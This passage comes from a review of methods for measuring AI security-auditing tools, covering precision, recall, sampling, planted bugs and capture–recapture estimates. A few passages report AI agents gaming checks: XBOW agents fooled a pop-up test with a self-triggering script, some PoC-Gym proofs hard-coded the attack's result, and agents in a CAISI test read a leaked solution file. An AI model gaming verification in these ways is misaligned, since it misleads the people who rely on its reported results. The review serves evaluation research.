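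This fits a pattern in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, described in the previous section: when AI alone does better than people alone, the two together tend to do worse than the AI alone. The student study is weak evidence about professionals, because only three of the 41 students were rated as experts. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to work without AI, so the study can't show how much the assistant helped.

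The two assistant studies had different results on whether experience with AI matters. In the competition, some students who knew little about security but had often used AI for it achieved competitive scores. In the reverse-engineering study, experience with language models made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that the reverse engineers mostly clicked on prompts written by the researchers, while the students had to write their own. If so, auditors with a well-designed interface could do without learning to write good prompts.

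People and agents often found different puzzles hard. Agents struggled, for example, with puzzles that required a lot of interaction with a running system. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting an agent do most of the work while a person occasionally redirects it and checks the results. They did not test this arrangement, which would be the most useful one to compare with an agent working alone.

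### Repairs that leave the vulnerability in place

Helping to find a flaw is different from helping to repair it, and a bad repair can be hard to notice. Biolo and colleagues call a patch a "fake fix" if it passes the visible tests of the program's normal functions but fails a security test. Participants can see some of the security tests while they work. The hidden ones try different attacks on the same weakness and run only once, when the participant submits the patch.

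Suppose a programmer repairs Secrets by rejecting any file name that contains `../`, the sequence for moving up one folder. The attack described earlier would fail, and the visible tests would pass. But if the program still accepted a full path from the top of the disk, an attacker could read the same file. A hidden test that tried a full path would expose the fake fix.

The researchers expect AI help to make repairs faster but produce more fake fixes. So far they have reported only a pilot with eight PhD students, which had the opposite result for fake fixes. Of 16 repairs by hand, seven were secure and two were fake fixes. Of 16 repairs with GPT-4o mini, eight were secure and none was a fake fix. The difference in fake fixes means very little, because even if the two methods were equally prone to them, chance would put both fake fixes among the manual repairs about one time in four.

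The pilot's timings are no more conclusive. Repairs took an average of 13.8 minutes with the model and 15.6 by hand, but seven of the assisted attempts and five of the manual ones hit the 20-minute limit.

Biolo and colleagues also cite an observational study in which 17 professional developers tried an AI tool for finding and repairing vulnerabilities in production code. Only 18% of its alerts and 25% of its repairs were useful without significant problems. The tool used GPT-4 and an older model, so a current one might do much better, but the study shows how few suggestions may prove useful in code that developers know well.

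### Two smaller and older tests

One security study, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), tested people, an AI model and the two together. In it, 34 people tried to spot phishing emails, and 24 others, none of them professional security analysts, tried to spot intrusions in network traffic records. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of real attacks detected) into one number between 0 and 1.

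| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusions | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The study has the right design and both rows show enhancement, but six emails and four traffic samples are too few to support a conclusion. The model's scores are what it would get by flagging all three phishing emails and two of the three genuine ones, and by detecting one of the two intrusions. A single different answer on either task would have put the model ahead of the pair. In the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first and then with the model, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

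*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports Meta's test of whether its Llama 3 405B model made people better attackers. The 62 participants were Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security. They spent an hour attacking a practice system with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a similar system with the model's help. Novices completed 22% more stages of the attack with the model and experts 6% fewer, but neither difference was significant. Practice should have improved results in the second hour, so the experts' lack of improvement suggests that the model was little use to them.

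### Evidence from experienced programmers

The reverse-engineering study and the Meta study both found that experts gained little, but both used models from 2024. METR's two studies of experienced programmers, described in the previous section, suggest that such results can change quickly. In the first, AI slowed the programmers down. The second, begun later the same year, estimated a speed-up, though METR considers that estimate unreliable. The small benefit of GPT-4o to expert reverse engineers still doesn't show that today's tools do nothing for expert auditors.

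People also notice mistakes sooner in programming than in auditing. A programmer whose AI-written code doesn't work usually finds out when the program fails, but an auditor who accepts a model's wrong conclusion that a function is safe may never find out. An auditor could therefore save as much time as a programmer does and still produce a worse report.

### What audit firms and AI companies argue

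Sigma Prime, the blockchain audit firm for which Baird wrote, favours engineers working with AI. Baird rejects AI-only reviews of blockchain systems because of the harm one missed flaw can do. That harm is a good reason to demand a narrow margin before letting a tool replace people, but it doesn't show that engineers with AI miss fewer flaws than AI alone. None of the studies above compared the two using professionals. Sigma Prime also sells audits by engineers, so it would lose business if clients came to trust AI-only reviews.

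The case for AI-only audits has stronger measurements to support it. Three models matched the best people on two small programs, ARTEMIS outscored nine of ten professionals, and an agent beat most of the student teams. Newer models have also overtaken all the models tested, or probably will soon. But the researchers who reported the ARTEMIS result had built the system and designed the scoring, and none of the tests required reviewing a client's whole codebase.

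OpenAI and Anthropic would profit from AI-only audits because they sell the models those audits would depend on. Even so, people checked the models' findings in OpenAI's Linux project and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. This suggests that neither company yet trusts its models to validate and rate findings on their own, but it doesn't show that the search needed people.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks make up an audit. A tool may search for flaws better than a firm's engineers, as its vendor claims, while the firm's clients still need those engineers to validate the findings. Audit firms could supply some of the missing evidence from their ordinary work by saving the tool's raw findings before an engineer edits them, then comparing them with the final report. This would show which real flaws the engineers added and which false ones they removed. Someone else would have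 to check the rejected findings to learn which real flaws the engineers dismissed.

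## Measuring how many reported findings are real

Before an audit firm can score a tool's raw findings, someone has to decide which are real. The best available decision on each finding is called the reference answer. Testers use different methods to reach it, and their choice can change a score drastically.

Scorers also need to agree on what "real" means. *VEX-Bench* (2026) collects 75 cases in which a scanner reported a known vulnerability in a library that a project uses. In 53 of them, an attacker can't exploit the flaw in that project, usually because the project never runs the vulnerable code. A scorer who asks whether the project contains a vulnerable library would count most of those 53 reports as real, but a client who wants to know whether the flaw puts the project at risk would call them false.

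### Sources of the reference answer

| Source | Real flaws it can reject | False findings it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Running the flaw | Flaws that are hard to trigger | Intended behavior, or a proof that fools the check |
| Known flaws and their patches | Flaws that nobody has recorded | Unrelated reports about the patched code |
| Independent experts | Flaws that all of them misjudge | Convincing reports that nobody tried to run |
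| The maintainer's decision | Flaws the maintainer considers out of scope | Harmless reports that the maintainer fixes anyway |

Exploiting a reported flaw gives the strongest evidence that it is real. In the 2025 talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt describes how the security company XBOW does this. The testers plant a long random string, called a canary, where an attacker should not be able to read it, such as in a file on the server or in another user's private profile. If the AI agent returns the string, it has bypassed an access restriction, and ordinary code can confirm this without AI. For SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, the testers ask the agent for one request that makes the database pause for one second and another that makes it pause for five, then time both themselves.

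Agents sometimes passed weaker checks without finding anything. To test for cross-site scripting, which runs an attacker's script in another user's browser, XBOW opened a web address supplied by the agent and looked for a pop-up. One agent supplied an address that was itself a script, so the pop-up appeared whether or not the target had a flaw. Another made a quoting mistake and read the password file on its own machine instead of the target's. Some programs for home storage servers let users read any file by design, so a finding there can legitimately pass a check and still not be a vulnerability.

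*PoC-Gym* (2026) examines proofs of concept that passed when run but never reached the known flaw. Some had the attack's result hard-coded, and others simulated the vulnerable behavior themselves. Careful checking can keep such errors rare. When *SmartPoC* (2025) tested reported flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), experts upheld about 98% of the findings it confirmed through execution.

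A failed attempt to exploit a flaw shows much less than a successful one. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates that about half of a sample of published security advisories came without a proof of exploit, so a scorer who accepted only demonstrated flaws would reject many real ones. Dolan-Gavitt adds that faulty permission checks and business-logic flaws are hard to confirm automatically. Stricter checks reject more real flaws, though they also let in fewer false findings. For example, if an agent claims that it can read any file on a server, the tester can ask for one request that returns the password file or, more strictly, for a script that returns whichever file the tester names.

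Testers can instead start from flaws that somebody has already fixed. They run the tool on the old version of the code and count a finding as real if it falls in the part that the fix changed. The patched version serves as a control, because a tool that reports the same flaw there isn't responding to the flaw. In *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), researchers at Semgrep, which sells a code scanner, patched the flaws that several models had found and scanned the code again, and the models stopped reporting them.

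Findings elsewhere in the code are the difficulty. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) counts an alert as real only if it leads to the methods involved in a recorded vulnerability. Every other alert counts as false, including any that describes a real flaw nobody has recorded. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, provide figures that show how much this can matter. They took 50 random CodeQL alerts from old versions of Java projects. Matching the alerts to known patches identified two as real. One of the researchers then inspected the other 48 and judged 17 of them real as well. Matching alone would have put CodeQL's precision on this sample at 4% instead of 38%. (An alert counted as real here if it described the code accurately, which is a lower bar than being exploitable.)

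That inspection took about 20 hours and relied mostly on one person's judgement. For a later set of 50 alerts, two people labelled each one independently. They agreed on 43, or 86%, and settled the other seven by discussion. Given how often each of them answered "real", they would have agreed on about 49% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, divides their agreement above chance by the most they could have achieved above chance, which gives (86 − 49) / (100 − 49), or about 0.73. When experienced people disagree on one alert in seven, a difference of two or three percentage points between two tools may only reflect who did the labelling.

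The maintainer usually knows best what the program is supposed to do, which helps in judging findings that depend on the threat model. But maintainers are deciding whether to act on a report, and they may decline a real flaw or fix it without telling anyone. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a substantial share of security fixes never enters the public record. Acceptance rates also depend on who sends the reports. The same paper puts the valid share of reports to curl's bug bounty at about 5% by mid-2025, but that figure covers all submissions, with or without AI, so it doesn't measure any particular tool.

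A firm can combine these sources by running code to test findings where possible, giving the rest to two experts who don't see each other's answers, and asking the maintainer only about intended behavior.

### Flaws the model has already seen

A model may also remember published flaws from its training data, which makes them a weaker test. *OpenAnt* (2026) warns that this data probably includes popular test sets such as the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java programs, about half of which contain planted bugs. *OpenAnt* also cites an analysis of software engineering tests in which models passed up to 4.9 times as often on leaked samples as on others.

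Answers can also leak during the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, discovered that agents had found the solution to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file it had accidentally left accessible to them. It warns that a project's version history can reveal solutions in the same way.

Xiong and Zhang tested for memorisation by giving three models only the file names from the OWASP Benchmark and asking which files were vulnerable. The models did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model might recognise the code without recognising the file name. In *Grounded or Gamed?*, Semgrep renamed the variables and functions without changing what the program did, and the models still reported 78% to 100% of their original findings.

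The safest test uses flaws that became public after the model's training ended. An audit firm's own past audits may be an even better source, if neither the code nor the reports have been published.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision, the share of reported findings that are real, depends heavily on the base rate, or how common real vulnerabilities are in the code the tool examines.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable. A tool catches 90% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore makes 18 real reports and about 100 false ones, so its precision is 18/118, or 15%. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1%, it would make about 10 false reports, and its precision would be 18/28, or 64%. The general formula is:

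```
precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)
```

Here b is the base rate (0.002 in the example), r is the share of vulnerable functions caught, and f is the false positive rate, the share of sound functions wrongly flagged. When b is tiny, f affects precision far more than r does. Catching all 20 vulnerable functions instead of 18 would raise the first tool's precision only from 15% to 17%. Dolan-Gavitt uses this arithmetic to explain why XBOW checks its agents' findings with ordinary code, since asking a model whether a flaw was real let through too many false ones.

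The formula also explains why a tool can score much lower in practice than on a test set. Many test sets contain about as many vulnerable samples as safe ones. On such a set, the tool that wrongly flags 1% of sound code would have a precision of 99%.

Checking findings in a separate stage helps because real flaws are much more common among the reports than in the code being searched. About 15% of the first tool's 118 reports are real, while 0.2% of the functions it searched contain a flaw. A checker that keeps 90% of the real reports and 10% of the false ones would leave about 16 real and 10 false. This would raise precision to 62% but lose about two real flaws. The estimate assumes that the checker doesn't repeat the searcher's mistakes. If the same model does both jobs, it may accept its own false reports.

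### Sampling findings for review

Xiong and Zhang's annotator took about 24 minutes per alert. At that pace, checking 1,000 findings would take 400 hours, so most firms will have to check a sample and estimate how many of the rest are real.

If 45 of 50 sampled findings are real, the best estimate of precision is 90%, but a different sample of 50 might have given another figure. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. That comes from Wilson's formula, where p is the share found real, n is the sample size and z is 1.96:

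```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when nearly all the findings are real. If 50 out of 50 checked findings were real, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that no uncertainty remains. Wilson's formula gives 93% to 100%.

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks, as with the margin in a non-inferiority test. The size of the whole batch matters little unless the batch is small. To estimate a share to within five percentage points, a tester needs to check at most 385 findings, even from an unlimited supply. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* needed 382 from a pool of 52,024 and sampled 500. For a batch of 400 findings, an equally precise estimate would take about 200 checks.

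The sample should be random within each severity and each type of flaw. Suppose a tool reports 900 minor findings and 100 critical ones. A plain random sample of 50 would contain about five critical findings, too few to say anything useful about the ones the client cares about most. The firm could check 50 of each instead:

| | Findings reported | Findings checked | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
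| Minor | 900 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Critical | 100 | 50 | 26 | 52% |

In the sample, 96% of the minor flaws the tool reported were real, but only 52% of the critical ones were. To get the tool's overall precision, the firm has to weight each percentage by that severity's share of the full batch: 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 52%, or about 92%. The unweighted figure, 74 real findings out of 100 checked, is too low because critical findings make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the batch.

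Reviewers who choose which findings to check will tend to pick those that are quick to check, or start at the top of the list, where a tool may have put the findings it rated with the highest confidence. Merging duplicates before drawing the sample also helps, because otherwise one mistake that the tool repeated in 30 places would count as 30 false findings.

The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. For *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), researchers sampled 6,442 reports from many tools and projects, calculated precision with the proper weighting, and found that the AI tools still produced high rates of false findings. But Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assessed the reports. If it made systematic mistakes, a larger sample would have narrowed the interval without correcting the resulting error in the estimate.

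### Semgrep's tests from 2025 and 2026

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested how well two coding agents could find six types of flaw in 11 open-source web applications written in Python. Researchers checked all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on running software. Claude Code, using the Sonnet 4 model, was right in 46 of its 330 findings (14%), and Codex, using o4-mini, was right in 21 of 115 (18%). The intervals around those figures (11% to 18% and 12% to 26%) overlap, so the test doesn't show that Codex was more precise.

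The results varied greatly by type of flaw. Codex was right in 8 of its 17 reports of path traversal, which lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder, but in none of its 28 reports of cross-site scripting. Claude Code did best on insecure direct object references (IDOR), where a program returns a record without checking that the user may see it. Of its 59 IDOR reports, 13 were real. Many of the others had looked correct until the researchers tested them.

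Results also differed by application. All ten of Claude Code's IDOR reports in one application were real, while all seven in another were false. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Findings from the same application tend to be right or wrong together, so 50 findings spread over ten applications give a better estimate of how often a tool is right than 50 from one. The Wilson interval assumes that findings are independent, so it will be too narrow for a sample from a single project.

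The prompt may have lowered the scores by encouraging the agents to report flaws that weren't real. It said that several flaws of the type in question had already been reported and asked the agents to find them all.

Both models are now long out of date. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (June 2026) reports a precision of 71% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 69% for both GPT-5.5 and Semgrep's own product. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026) covers only IDOR flaws, in four codebases where people had reviewed 275 possible flaws and judged 144 real. Precision ranged from 68% to 89%, with Claude Opus 5 at 77%. In 2025, Claude Code's precision on IDOR flaws was 22%. Models have very probably improved since then, but Semgrep also changed the codebases, prompts and scoring, so the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results doesn't show by how much.

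The August ranking is much less certain than it looks. Anthropic's Mythos came fifth of 17 with a precision of 80%. It matched 20 real flaws, which implies about 25 reports, and the 95% interval for 20 out of 25 is 61% to 91%, wider than the gap between the best and worst models. Semgrep also scored Mythos with an AI judge but scored the others with fixed matching rules. The model with the highest precision, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found fewer than 7% of the real flaws, so a buyer who went by precision alone would have chosen a tool that rarely reports anything.

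### Whether the same findings come back

In Semgrep's 2025 test, three identical runs of Claude Code on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped.

Snyk (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications and compared their findings with 44 from its own rule-based scanner, Snyk Code. Across the five configurations, the models made 158 different findings that matched Snyk's list, and 134 of them (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that weren't on the list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

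Part of that contrast may come from the way Snyk counted. It credited a model with a match if the type of flaw was right, even if the file and line were wrong. But it counted findings outside the list as different if their line numbers differed, so a model that reported the same flaw at line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next would have appeared to make two findings, each seen once. Snyk acknowledges that other counting rules would change the percentages.

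The instability also varied by model. Of the 60 unlisted findings from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, 37 appeared only once. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort reported five unlisted findings, and each appeared more than once. In *Grounded or Gamed?*, Semgrep scored the stability of models' findings over five scans of one repository, where 1 means every scan returned the same findings. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.95, while two open-weight models, Kimi K2.7 and GLM-5.2, scored 0.63.

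Repetition doesn't prove that a finding is real. One of Snyk's applications contains a function called `dbQuery` that appears to send a user's input to a database but only prints the text and returns an empty list. Every model wrongly reported SQL injection there in every run, 25 times in total. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed, and Snyk accepts that this one is probably real.

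Snyk's reference list comes from Snyk Code, a product it sells, so the 59% to 92% "precision" it reports for the models only measures their agreement with that product. Snyk acknowledges this and plans to use an independent reference. The repeatability figures depend less on the list because they compare each model with itself.

Running a tool several times, as GitHub recommends, also affects precision. Suppose each run reports the same 10 real findings and 10 new false ones. The precision of one run is 50%, but after five runs the firm has 10 real findings and 50 false ones, which is a precision of 17%. Keeping only findings that appear at least twice would remove the false ones in this example. In practice, it would keep recurring errors like the `dbQuery` report and might discard a real flaw that the tool reported only once, so a firm should use repetition to decide what to check first.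 Testers should report precision for a single run and for the merged results, because a buyer may use the tool either way.

### Telling vulnerable code from safe code

AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces the Deception Benchmark (2026), which tests whether a model can recognise safe code that looks dangerous. In one kind of sample, user input goes into a database query, but in a form that the database can't execute as a command. In another, a network rule elsewhere blocks an attack that the code alone would allow. AWS tested 12 models on 9,695 scored samples, about half of them vulnerable. The models answered in a single pass, without tools. AWS tried both a direct question and a prompt that demanded a proof of exploit.

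| | Safe code flagged, direct | Flaws missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof demanded | Flaws missed, proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |

When asked directly whether code was vulnerable, most models flagged nearly every sample. Their precision ranged from 52% to 71%, compared with about 52% for flagging every sample. Requiring a proof removed many false alarms but made the models dismiss more real flaws. No model kept both its false-alarm rate and its missed-flaw rate below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use.

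These rates would be much lower on ordinary code. While building the test, AWS tried each sample on leading models and dropped the ones that were easy for them, so the remaining safe samples are unusually easy to mistake for vulnerable ones. Any model AWS used for this selection would also be at a disadvantage against the others, which makes the ranking hard to interpret.

The labels appear accurate. Several reviewers examined each one without seeing the others' conclusions, and AWS removed disputed samples from the scoring instead of relabelling them. A human check of 100 random samples found no errors, which by Wilson's formula is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%. But removing disputed samples also removed some of the cases that auditors find hardest. Amazon has a commercial interest in the comparison because it includes Amazon's Nova model, which finished in the lower half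 for accuracy with both prompts.

AWS doubts that letting a model take more steps would solve the problem, because nothing the model can run will prove that code is safe. Xiong and Zhang's results partly contradict this. Claude Sonnet 4 left 23% of the safe programs in the OWASP Benchmark flagged as vulnerable when given a single prompt, and 6% when it worked as an agent that could open other files and do calculations. An agent could, for example, open a helper file and discover that a value that looked like user input was a constant. The weaker DeepSeek Chat gained nothing from working as an agent, and often drifted from checking the alert to looking for other problems.

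### Filtering out false alarms

University researchers Xiong and Zhang tested AI as a filter for alerts from rule-based scanners. At least one of four scanners flagged 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs in the OWASP Benchmark (98.3%). Their best combination of agent and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut that share to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable programs it finished examining (22%).

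The filter's effect on precision depends on what share of the alerts are real. On the benchmark, where about 52% were real, the filter would raise precision to about 93%. On a batch of 1,000 alerts with only 20 real ones, the same error rates would leave about 16 real alerts and 63 false ones, for a precision of 20%. Reviewers would have 921 fewer alerts to read but would never see four of the real flaws.

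The filter dismissed about 1% of real SQL injections, but 77% of real cases of weak encryption and 85% of real cases of weak hashing. A firm could reasonably let it discard SQL injection alerts and still have people read every cryptography alert.

Some apparent errors in the other direction came from the reference answer. Many of the benchmark's encryption programs can show users internal error details. The agents noticed this and called the alert real, but the benchmark lists those programs as safe because their encryption is sound. The benchmark is right under the rule that a finding is a claim about one particular flaw, though an auditor might still have wanted to know about the error details.

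On the 50 alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 with the agent program OpenHands recognised 93% of the false alerts, the best rate of any combination, but it also dismissed two thirds of the real ones. DeepSeek Chat with the same program dismissed no real alerts but recognised only 39% of the false ones.

The most encouraging result came from 50 alerts in C and C++ projects whose flaws developers had fixed 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. SWE-agent with that model recognised 21 of the 22 false alerts and dismissed only one of the 28 real ones. With so few real alerts, however, the true rate at which it dismisses them could be as high as 18%. At least 12 of the 22 false alerts wrongly reported that a variable was never used, which an agent can disprove by searching for the variable's name. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the agent would answer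 harder questions, such as whether an attacker can get past a permission check.

A more cautious approach is to set the filter so that it discards no real findings in a trial, even if it then removes fewer false ones. *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models* (Wagner, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tried this on 114 scanner findings from a commercial developer's project. A panel of three senior experts had judged 49 of them real. The best of the models tested, all of which are now old, removed 22 of the 65 false findings without discarding a real one. Because the trial included only 49 real findings, this result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 7%, so a firm using such a filter would still need to check a random sample of what it discards.

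## Estimating what the tool missed

Recall is the share of the code's real vulnerabilities that the tool reported. It is harder to measure than precision because a firm can check the tool's findings, but nobody has a list of all the flaws in a real program. When a tool reports nothing, the code may be sound or the tool may have missed its flaws.

The winner of the AI Cyber Challenge failed in this way. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the competition for AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of the August 2025 final and reported that Team Atlanta's system silently failed on every task involving POI, a Java library with seven known flaws for the systems to find. It kept sending signals that it was running but recorded no other activity. In an audit of a client's code, an empty report from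 that system would have looked like a sign that the code had no flaws.

Checking a random sample of the code that the tool didn't flag rarely helps. In the earlier example of 10,000 functions, the tool caught 18 of the 20 vulnerable ones, which left two among roughly 9,900 unflagged functions. An auditor would have to review about 2,900 of those to have a 50% chance of including at least one vulnerable function, and might then fail to recognise the flaw. Testers therefore estimate recall from bugs they have planted, from old code whose flaws were discovered later, or from the overlap between independent searches.

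### Planted bugs

A planted bug should look like a mistake the project's own programmers could have made. In Outline, for instance, a tester could take a function that correctly requires permission to manage a document and change it to require only permission to edit the document. The tester then exploits the change on a test copy to confirm that it is a vulnerability, and removes anything that would reveal it, such as an entry in the version history.

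The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of the final's 63 flaws by hand. The flaws were based on publicly known vulnerabilities but were new, so that the models could not rely on memorised training data. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Thirty-three of the flaws could be anywhere in a project, and the other 30 were in a recent change to the code. Eight further changes contained no planted flaw.

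Planted bugs are often easier to find than real ones, so testing with them tends to overstate the share of real bugs a tool finds. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) cites this difference as a reason earlier attempts to estimate software reliability from planted defects were inaccurate. Suppose a tester plants 20 bugs, and the tool finds 15 of them along with 12 real flaws. If it also finds 75% of the real flaws, the program had 16 and the tool missed four. But if the real flaws are harder to find and it finds only 40% of them, the program had 30 and the tool missed 18.

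Easy bugs are still useful for detecting breakdowns. One in each component would have exposed a failure like the one on POI.

A tool that finds all 30 planted bugs could still miss up to about 10% of similar bugs, at the usual 95% confidence. A tool with a 10% miss rate would find all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after *n* bugs without a miss is 3/*n*, so a tool would have to find about 300 out of 300 to bring the limit down to 1%. The limit applies only to bugs like the planted ones, and 30 copies of the same mistake provide little more evidence than one.

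### The AI Cyber Challenge final

The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first put the number at 70, which would have made the share 77%, so even a count of planted flaws can be wrong. The systems also found 18 real flaws, but recall can't be calculated for those because nobody knows how many real flaws the projects contained.

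A firm that runs only one of these systems should expect to find fewer than 86%, because that figure combines the results of all seven. Each team also had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to how reliably the systems ran. The network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why the systems in second and third place stopped making progress partway through. After a memory failure, another team's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw and nothing else.

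At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%), according to the organisers' AIxCC presentation. Some of the improvement may have come from changes in the final, which used different flaws and gave teams more freedom over their computing. But all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably find more.

The competition also favoured some kinds of flaw. To prove a vulnerability, a system had to supply an input that made the program behave abnormally, for example by crashing. Outline's faulty permission check doesn't crash anything, so the 86% is weak evidence about how well AI finds such flaws.

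### Known flaws in old code

Testers can also measure recall, like precision, on old versions of programs. The flaws in those versions are real, which avoids artificially easy bugs.

Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, used only flaws that became public after their model's training data ended, to avoid any it might have memorized. They sampled 60 functions from 622 recent vulnerabilities and checked by hand whether each contained the flaw. Ten did not, because they only called the faulty code or had merely been edited in the same repair. Without this check, the study would have wrongly counted the tools as missing flaws in those ten functions.

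Liu and Böhme's tool, CREED, asks a model what a function does, what its programmer must have assumed, whether each assumption is reasonable, and when it would fail. One of the 50 functions handles logins and returns the same error for an unknown email address as for a wrong password, so that an attacker can't learn who has an account. But it performs a slow calculation on the password only if the account exists. An attacker can therefore tell whether an account exists by timing the reply, a flaw that only CREED found.

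All the methods in the table used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The third column counts the flaws that each method reported in the old code but not in the repaired code.

| Method | Flaws found, out of 50 | Found, and not reported after the repair | Findings per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | 39 | 33 | 7.9 |
| Simple prompt, with extended reasoning | 34 | 26 | 11.3 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 27 | 27 | 5.2 |
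| Several agents debating | 21 | 20 | 3.3 |

CREED's recall of 78% has a 95% interval of about 65% to 87%. Its lead over the simple prompt could be luck. Even if CREED found everything the simple prompt found and five more flaws, two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided about once in 16 tests. The scoring also has some error, because another model matched findings to flaws. People confirmed the matches it accepted, but it wrongly rejected two of CREED's correct explanations, so the correct count for CREED is 41 flaws.

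When Liu and Böhme used the debating agents to filter CREED's findings, findings per discovered flaw fell from 7.9 to 2.8, but the number of flaws found also fell, from 39 to 18.

These results don't cover finding the vulnerable function, a difficult part of an audit, because CREED was given it. *Antaeus* (2026) describes a test in which tools searched whole repositories for 35 logic flaws. The Antaeus tool found 20 (57%), and its strongest competitor found 13. A newer version of Claude didn't increase the total, while GPT-5.4 found 14 with the same software.

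Recall also varies between runs. On average, Antaeus found a flaw it was able to detect in more than 85% of its runs, but each of the general-purpose agents in the comparison found a flaw it was able to detect in under 60% of its runs.

Even a set of recent, real flaws probably makes tools look better than they are, because it contains only flaws that someone has found. If AI tools found some of them, the bias towards AI tools will be even greater.

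### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by marking a first catch, releasing it, and counting how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggests estimating undiscovered vulnerabilities the same way.

Suppose a team finds 30 flaws and a tool, working separately, finds 40, with 20 in common. The tool has found two thirds of the team's flaws. If it has also found two thirds of all the flaws, there must be 60:

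```
total = team × tool / both = 30 × 40 / 20 = 60
```

The team and the tool have together found 50 flaws (30 + 40 − 20), so about 10 remain. The estimate has a standard error of about 5 from chance alone, so the number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20.

The formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. Geer recommends adding one to each of the three numbers and subtracting one from the result. With catches of 41 and 62 frogs, and six frogs caught both times, this lowers the estimate from 424 to 377. In the audit example, the correction makes almost no difference.

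Both lists must contain only real flaws. If 10 of the tool's findings outside the overlap were false, the estimate would be 45 instead of 60. The scorers also need a consistent rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw, because a stricter rule that reduced the overlap to 15 would raise the estimate to 80.

A more serious problem is that the formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find. Suppose the program really has 75 flaws, of which 25 are easy and 50 are hard:

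| | Present | Team finds | Tool finds | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 50 |
| All | 75 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The team and the tool both find most of the easy flaws, so their lists overlap heavily and the combined search looks more complete than it is. The formula gives an estimate of 10 remaining flaws, but there are 25. Estimating each group separately gives the right total. Geer passes on this advice from earlier research on design reviews, with the condition that more than one reviewer finds some of the flaws in each group. In practice, auditors can group flaws by type, but some flaws of the same type can still be much harder to find than others.

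If neither search can find a certain kind of flaw, the overlap between them cannot show that such flaws exist. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares nine tools for finding passwords and keys that web applications expose while running. All nine tools missed 27 (14%) of the 194 exposed credentials, which the researchers found only by hand.

Briand and colleagues tested capture–recapture on inspections by NASA professionals of software requirements documents with known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, sometimes substantially when there were fewer than four inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults.

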